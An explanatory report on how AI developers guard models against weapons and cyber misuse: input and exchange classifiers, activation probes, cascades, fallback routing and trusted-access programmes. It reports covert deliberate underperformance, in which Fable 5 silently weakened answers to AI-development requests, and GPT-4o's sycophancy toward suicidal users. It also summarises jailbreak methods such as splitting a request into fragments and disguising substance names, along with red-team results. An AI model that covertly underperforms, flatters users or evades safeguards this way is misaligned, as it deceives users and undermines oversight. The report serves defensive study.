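Anthropic introduced the method in February 2025 to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for every step of a project.

The classifiers' training started from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

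1. With Claude's help, the researchers used the constitution to generate many example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden.
2. They translated the examples into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. They trained two classifiers on the results, along with harmless requests from a contractor that taught the classifiers not to block too much.

One classifier read the user's request. The other read the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the request.

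In tests with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the model's compute. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got past all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could have updated them in a product.

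### Reading the request and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking text and having the model reassemble them. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous substances. A classifier that reads only the answer may be unable to tell what those names mean.

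Such disguises also make the model less capable. Under two attacks that combined both methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The redesign, published in January 2026, first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks each new batch of the answer in the context of everything before it. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

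The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was larger than the old output classifier, so the change raised the safeguard's compute by 50%. With it, human testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query.

### A cascade of two text classifiers

To reduce computation, the researchers put a classifier about a third the size of the main one in front of it. The smaller classifier's flags lead only to a closer check, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their collection. At that threshold, it escalated about 10% of traffic.

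If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units

The first stage accounts for 0.333 units of this, or 77%, which matches the published share. Running the second stage on every exchange would use 1 unit of compute, about 2.3 times as much as the cascade.

The reported reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier is larger, at 5.4 times, because the second stage also changed. It now used Claude Haiku 4.5 and more efficient software, which alone cut its compute by a factor of about three. Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9, not 5.4, so the published figures don't match exactly, possibly because of rounding. They would all match if the first stage used 43% as much compute as the second and escalated 13% of traffic. Either way, the newer classifier saved more compute than the cascade did.

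A first stage that cost nothing would cut the total by 77%. The researchers came close to that by using a probe.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The probe is cheap because it reuses activations, the numbers that the main model's layers have already computed for each token. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all the layers into one long list, a. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

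z = w · a + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token while the answer is still incomplete. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would label the lesson harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to rate it 50% likely to be harmful.

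The researchers made two changes to the training. They averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not trigger a flag. They also gave each position in the exchange a different weight when they calculated the probe's error:

weight of position t = e^(z_t/τ) ÷ sum of e^(z/τ) over all positions

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and τ, which was set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the harmless opening scores −3 and a later dangerous passage scores +3. The dangerous passage then gets 99.8% of the weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an entirely harmless exchange, a single passage that wrongly scores +3 also gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. This is useful in a system where one false alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

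The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate how likely each exchange was to be harmful, then trained the probe to reproduce this larger classifier's estimates. Training on yes-or-no labels from the original data worked about as well. Using more than a quarter of the training examples did not improve the probe.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks got through. With all three set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, the probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Using fewer layers or leaving out either change to the training made the probe worse. The probe also flagged more harmless science requests, which matters less if a flag only leads to a second check. Because the test used recorded attacks,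 the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

### Why a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers, which used more compute. To find out why, Cunningham and colleagues compared how the checks ranked attack attempts from least to most harmful. The probe and the text classifier ranked the attempts less similarly than the two text classifiers did.

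All the checks were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier has to interpret the exchange with its own, smaller network. The probe uses the activity of the main model, which has to decode a disguised request to answer it usefully. A disguise that confuses the smaller network may therefore still leave a recognisable pattern in the larger one. The text classifier, however, is a full language model, so it can relate distant parts of a conversation in ways that the probe's weighted sum can't.

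This explanation is plausible, but the rankings show only that the checks disagree, not why. Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is more likely to be true if the model's weights are secret, because someone with a copy of them could train their own probe and search for prompts that evade it.

### The production version

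The final version was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange during the answer. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, which on its own would mean an 88% chance of harm. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is −0.7, or a 33% chance. If the classifier is less certain and gives −1, the final score is 0.65, or 66%. The second stage can therefore outweigh the probe, but the probe's score still affects the result.

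In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If every exchange the probe escalated had been flagged for refusal, the system would have flagged about 110 times as many.

The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the average is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.433 for the earlier cascade. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, in line with the reported figure of about eight, and a more than 40-fold reduction from the single exchange classifier. The second stage uses almost all of the compute, so escalating half as much traffic would now save nearly half of it.

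Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% compute overhead on Claude Opus 4's traffic. The percentage would be higher for a main model that used less compute per answer, because the second stage would still use the same amount of compute.

The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is 87% below the 0.38% from 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the first cascade 0.036%, so the final system refused slightly more than the versions just before it. These rates include correct refusals, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the final system's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

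### How often people broke each version

The researchers paid outside testers to attack every version. Testers received eight questions about weapons and looked for one strategy that worked on all of them. Language models graded each answer against an unguarded model's answer, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high. A strategy that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

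| Version | Model guarded | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then combined score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

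The last row has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If the true rate were still 0.0187 and discoveries were independent, testers would have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have done so about 48% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break than the earlier cascade, but they do suggest that an eightfold cut in compute did not make it noticeably easier to break.

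The evidence for reading requests and answers together is stronger. The three versions that did so had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers.

The test conditions also changed between versions. The main models differed, but Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect, because earlier work found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers. For the last two versions, they raised the top reward to $35,000, showed testers sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The higher reward and the samples probably helped the testers. But they also paid less for strategies that worked on only some of the questions, which may have discouraged testers from submitting them.

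Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme found one against either of the last two versions, and the final version faced about 1,700 hours of attacks. However, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so a lack of successful attacks depends partly on who is attacking.

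The researchers found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could also work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end.

### Retraining the classifier instead of the main model

Both generations of the system move the safety training into smaller models, which developers can change without risking the main model's other abilities.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such change. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe in detail the harmless uses it should exempt, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic checked that the new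 classifier would still generally trigger on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad purposes. The 85% figure measures only how often the classifier triggers, so it can't show whether a larger number of dangerous requests now get through.

This was slower than editing an instruction, but staff could release the main model without waiting for a precise classifier. Anthropic estimates that waiting would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

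An operator can also move a classifier's threshold without any training. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It then sets a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the system blocks anyway to miss fewer dangerous ones. Fable 5 has a wider margin than earlier models, and it blocks a large share of low-risk work that Anthropic does not consider very concerning.

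Classifiers also let a company offer the same model with different restrictions. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest level of its severity scale.

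### Pausing an answer for review

OpenAI adopted a similar design in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which, like probes, monitor a model's internal activity. They guard Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, in higher-risk uses:

1. The activation classifier detects a pattern suggesting that the model may be about to produce harmful content.
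2. The software stops sending text to the user.
3. A safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policies, reviews the conversation.
4. If it confirms the danger, the software blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the answer continues.

This combines the advantages of parallel and blocking checks. Most users don't wait, because the first check runs while the model writes. A user who triggers a false alarm may notice a pause but still gets the answer.

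OpenAI also scans all GPT-5.6 conversations with a second cascade. A fast first stage checks only whether the text concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the safety reasoner determines whether to block it. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges instead of topics. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter will probably also escalate most harmless biology homework, so the compute required depends on how many users ask about the subject.

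OpenAI tested the whole cascade on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. For cybersecurity, checking prompts alone caught 74.9%, and checking the model's output alone 79.8%. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two checks mostly missed the same cases, since unrelated mistakes would have left only about 5% undetected instead of 19.4%.

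The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing the safeguards, often within hours. It had much more help than an ordinary attacker, including access to the wording of the policies and the safety reasoner's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. This result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the testers had different access and attacked safeguards for different subjects.

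OpenAI's own automated attacks, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours, also showed that a jailbreak need not make a model less capable. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best universal jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first, and never after further changes.

### Strengthening the main model as well

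OpenAI trains the main model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra show how the main model's share of the work has changed.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, most severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses, dual-use biology requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
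| Harmless biology requests answered | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Jailbreaks resisted, severe biological harm | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the first flagship model with activation classifiers, was itself slightly less strict than GPT-5.5 and refused far fewer harmless requests. Its trained refusals offered little protection against these jailbreaks, so most of the protection had to come from the external checks. For Astra, OpenAI kept the external checks and made the model's own refusals much stronger.

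OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. It can therefore choose between two policies at runtime while using the same weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions, at "significant compute cost", so some runtime checks still need a lot of compute even though probes need little.

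A new main model doesn't always need new safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to Sol and Luna, reports that both kept the safeguards from July. Activation classifiers are harder to reuse because internal activity differs between models, and OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each one. Anthropic's probe also depends on the activations of the model it guards. An operator that often replaces its main model will therefore have to retrain its least compute-intensive check each time, but it can keep using the same text classifier.

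SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

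## Handing a flagged request to another model

When a classifier flags a request, the operator can refuse it or use a fallback, which hands the request to a different model. Refusing is the safest response to a dangerous request, but it leaves the user with nothing if the flag was a false alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic both use fallbacks to keep dangerous work away from their most capable models. OpenAI has also used routing in ChatGPT to send people who seem distressed to a model that handles such conversations with more care.

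The same formula describes both uses. Let m be the share of risky requests that the classifier misses. Then

average harm = m × H1 + (1 − m) × H2

where H1 is the average harm when the original model answers a risky request, and H2 is the average harm when the second model does. Suppose H1 is 100, H2 is 10 and m is 5%. The average harm is then 5 + 9.5 = 14.5. Refusing every flagged request would make H2 zero and reduce the average to 5. But if anyone can already use the second model, a fallback gives an attacker nothing new, because they could have asked that model in the first place. The classifier then only has to withhold whatever the stronger model adds.

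### GPT-5.3-Codex and suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes it as the first model the company treats as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. It also added classifiers that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

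The router deals with requests whose purpose is hard to judge from their wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user may want to fix the vulnerabilities or exploit them. Refusing would obstruct ordinary defensive work, while a full answer might help an attacker. If the router falls back to GPT-5.2, both kinds of user get that model's answer.

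At first, OpenAI applied many of these checks to whole accounts. An account-level check can detect a pattern spread over many requests, but a false alarm also affects the user's later, harmless work. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no percentage.

Developers could check their request logs to see which model had answered. Other users depended on notices, which at first appeared only in a test version of Codex's command-line program. OpenAI said it would add them everywhere else within days. Users could report mistaken rerouting, and those who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity.

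### What happens when Claude Fable 5 falls back

Anthropic made fallback a central part of Claude Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Opus 4.8 also took over in cases of suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus. The user can switch back to Fable 5, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

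The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything about a restricted subject. The classifiers need to check all of this because an attacker could otherwise put a forbidden request in an attached document, but it makes false alarms harder for users to understand.

Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 get no fallback unless they ask for one. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain what their software receives:

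1. Anthropic's server blocks the request and returns the code for a successful request, along with a stop reason of "refusal". It usually adds a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".
2. If the developer has enabled server-side fallback for that request, the server sends it to Opus 4.8.
3. If the block comes partway through an answer, the server keeps the text that Fable 5 has already written, marks the switch, and has Opus continue from there.
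4. Later turns go straight to Opus.

Software that looks only for error codes may treat a refusal as a normal answer. Developers have to enable the fallback on every request, including requests from retry buttons and subagents. In a system with several agents, only the agent that receives a refusal moves to Opus, so the finished work may come from two models. The usage record reliably shows which model answered, whereas the marker in the text is missing on later turns that go straight to Opus.

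### How well the classifiers held up

Anthropic ran cyberattack tests with the fallback turned off, so that flagged requests failed. Fable 5 made no progress on the tests, which did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. In a separate test by an outside partner, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

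Before launch, an external programme that paid for successful attacks on the system produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Anthropic reports in Fable 5's system card that, with the fallback on, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. This is the intended result, but it also means that a legitimate security researcher whose request is flagged by mistake pays for Fable 5 and gets the abilities of an older model.

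### The share of sessions affected

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured in December 2025 comes from a different system, the classifiers built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5's classifiers covered much more, including most questions about biology and chemistry.

The figures also use different units. A session counts once if any request in it falls back. If each of n requests has an independent probability p of being flagged, then

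share of sessions with a fallback = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each request has a 0.05% chance of fallback, a session of 20 requests has a 1% chance of at least one, and a session needs 103 requests to reach 5%. Counting by session therefore explains part of the difference, and the broader classifiers probably explain much of the rest. For Fable 5 at launch, the right figure is "under 5% of sessions".

An average over all users also doesn't show how often any one user sees a fallback. A biologist may see one in nearly every session even if most people never do. Fallbacks were clearly concentrated in some benchmarks too. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%.

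Anthropic's figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of harmless requests, so it is not a false-positive rate either. But most of the fallbacks were probably false alarms, because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch harmless requests as well, and few users ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

### Who pays for a fallback

Switching between models wastes some computation. Opus can't reuse the keys and values that the server stored for Fable 5, so it has to process the whole conversation again.

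Anthropic initially absorbed most of this cost. Under the June 2026 rules that Bricken and colleagues describe, the customer paid nothing for Fable 5's input if the block came before Fable 5 had written anything. Opus's input would normally have cost 1.25 or 2 times the base price, because the server had to store it afresh. Anthropic instead charged 10% of the base price, as if the input were already stored.

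By September, Anthropic was charging the full input price for requests stopped by its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers, even if Fable had written nothing. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these classifiers have the lowest false-positive rates. Early blocks for cybersecurity remain free. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology question attached to 100,000 tokens of new documents costs $1 before Opus answers, while a similar cybersecurity question costs nothing at that stage.

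The charge makes repeated attacks more expensive, but honest users also pay it when the classifier flags them by mistake. If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already written. In either case, the customer also pays for Opus's answer at Opus's rates, and Anthropic credits them for the input that Opus has to process again.

### Replacing a classifier in 18 days

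Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

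The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic trained and tested the classifier in 18 days and announced no change to Fable 5 itself.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

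The reported jailbreak was also less serious than the suspension suggests. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In the earlier formula, H1 and H2 were about equal for this task, so sending it to Opus 4.8 withheld very little. The stricter classifier would matter more if the technique could also have unlocked something only Fable 5 could do.

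Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, and the Amazon researchers' finding would score low on it. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

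### Narrowing the biology classifier

At launch, Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 because it was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons topics would be enough. One reason was a test in which models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shells of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Models in Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

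The retrained classifier of August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. This let Fable 5 answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help. Anthropic kept the fallback for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research. Anthropic didn't break down the original fallbacks by subject, so the 85% reduction can't be used to calculate the new share of all sessions with a fallback.

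By then, the flagged biology requests were going to Claude Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests still went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains the difference. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at biology, but not as capable as Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry Anthropic most. Opus 5's cyber abilities are strong enough that some requests to it fall back to Opus 4.8. The later Opus 5.5 also hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

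The right model to hand a request to therefore depends on the subject, and it can change with each new model. An operator also has to keep an older model running for as long as newer ones fall back to it. If the operator later replaces that older model with a more capable one, the fallback will withhold less.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A fallback annoys customers less than a refusal does, but enough false alarms can still cause them to leave.

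### The dispute over hidden limits

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that operated without users being notified. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialised chips. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

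The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the original passage from the system card. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model. Anthropic would instead make its answers less effective, using methods such as these:

- changing the prompt
- activation steering
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest fixed

The first two are runtime measures. The third combines training with a runtime choice about when to use the extra weights.

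Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back.

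Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued mainly against the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, he accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even oversensitive ones, but asks why AI research didn't have a similar classifier. He argues that a model that becomes less capable without telling its user is itself misaligned.

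Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. From that week, flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The change addressed Lambert's main objection, though he felt it did not fully repair the broken trust. Howard's objection still stood because the restriction remained, and Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop it entirely. By contrast, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepted the restriction as legitimate but called the original policy a serious mistake.

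### Visible and hidden routing compared

Anthropic hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt has failed and can change a few words and try again until the notice disappears. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge from the answer whether the attempt worked. Anthropic said that a hidden classifier could therefore have a narrower target and produce very few false positives, while a visible one needs a wider safety margin to withstand probing. In the full statement, reproduced in frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that making the limits visible would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers.

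Keeping the handoff secret is an advantage, but probably a temporary one against capable opponents. An AI company that asks for faster training code can run the code and measure its speed, or send the same task to another model and compare the results. Secrecy works better against people who can't check the answers, but they are less likely to be building frontier models.

Hidden limits also make a classifier's mistakes hard to find. Users who see a fallback can report it, and Anthropic uses these reports to adjust its classifiers, but users who get a poor answer without explanation may blame the model or their own prompt. With hidden limits, Anthropic's estimate that false positives were rare would have depended almost entirely on its own checks.

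Visible routing also allows reproducible tests. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 of them fall back to Opus. If Fable 5 solves 90% of the tasks it handles and Opus solves 50% of the rest, the combined score is 82%. A tester who knows which model answered each task can report all three figures; otherwise, the 82% looks like Fable 5's own score. In a reply to Anthropic's announcement, one user said that evaluators could now filter their results by model, whereas hidden limits had made scores impossible to compare.

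Visible routing doesn't satisfy everyone. Another user complained that they would have asked Opus if they had wanted its answer, and that they now had to stop it, switch back and try again. But that user knew what had happened and could do something about it. For a product people use in their work, the case for visible routing is much stronger, even if it means more false alarms.

### Trusted access

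A classifier can examine only what passes through the model, and a defender and an attacker can send the same request. Trusted-access programmes therefore add information about the user. Under OpenAI's programme, which began as a pilot in February 2026, individuals verify their identity, while companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. Approved users can do potentially high-risk security work on GPT-5.3-Codex without disruption, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Security researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to a separate, invitation-only programme.

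Anthropic lifts its safeguards by subject. At launch, selected cybersecurity partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. For biology researchers, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Since the two models have the same weights, Anthropic could do this by changing which classifiers block a customer's requests. A safeguard trained into the weights would have been harder to remove for only one customer.

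These arrangements have since become two application programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists several models with advanced cyber capabilities that security teams can apply to use, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Verified life-science organisations can apply for similar access in their own field.

Verification reduces false alarms among people who do sensitive work, but an approved user may later misuse the model, and an attacker may steal an approved account. Independent researchers may also find it harder to qualify than large companies do. OpenAI acknowledged that its programme would not suit everyone, which was one reason it planned to check requests instead of accounts. Anthropic now combines the two approaches on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, where its safeguards also use signals about how trustworthy an account is.

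An operator that looks for misuse across many requests also has to keep data. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all traffic on models in Fable 5's class, partly to detect attacks that no single request would reveal. It said it would not train on this data, but some independent testers still withheld their private test questions. Anthropic has since announced a version of the monitoring that works on data stored in a customer's own systems.

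None of these controls protects the weights. Anthropic's system card warns that a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Someone with a stolen copy could run it without the classifiers or the fallback.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router meant to give better answers in sensitive or emotional conversations by switching ChatGPT to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted. The router judged each message separately, so the user's chosen model could return for the next one. ChatGPT would name the active model only if the user asked.

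The test followed problems with GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. The Decoder reports that an update in spring 2025 made the model more flattering and submissive, and that it sometimes affirmed destructive feelings, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. But many users had become attached to GPT-4o and found its successor, GPT-5, cold by comparison. When the router moved their messages to a GPT-5 model, they lost the personality they had chosen.

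OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for people in acute distress, but Turley described it much more broadly. A user's technical analysis, reported by The Decoder, found that the router often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, gpt-5-chat-safety. Questions about the model's personality or awareness also triggered a switch. Others reported similar results. This informal evidence can't establish how often the router made mistakes, but it fits Turley's account of what the router screened for.

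Critics found the router patronising and objected to the lack of notice. They also felt it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. These complaints resemble those about Fable 5's hidden limits, even though OpenAI meant the second model to help the user.

When a router checks for something rare, most of the messages it flags may be false alarms, even if it is fairly accurate. These do little harm if the second model answers just as well, but if its answers are colder or more restrictive, most of the people affected get a worse answer for no benefit.

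### Why the destination matters

In October 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, instead of a reasoning model, so that users would get helpful answers more quickly (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). The change applied when the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI said that mental-health experts had guided the changes, which helped ChatGPT calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services.

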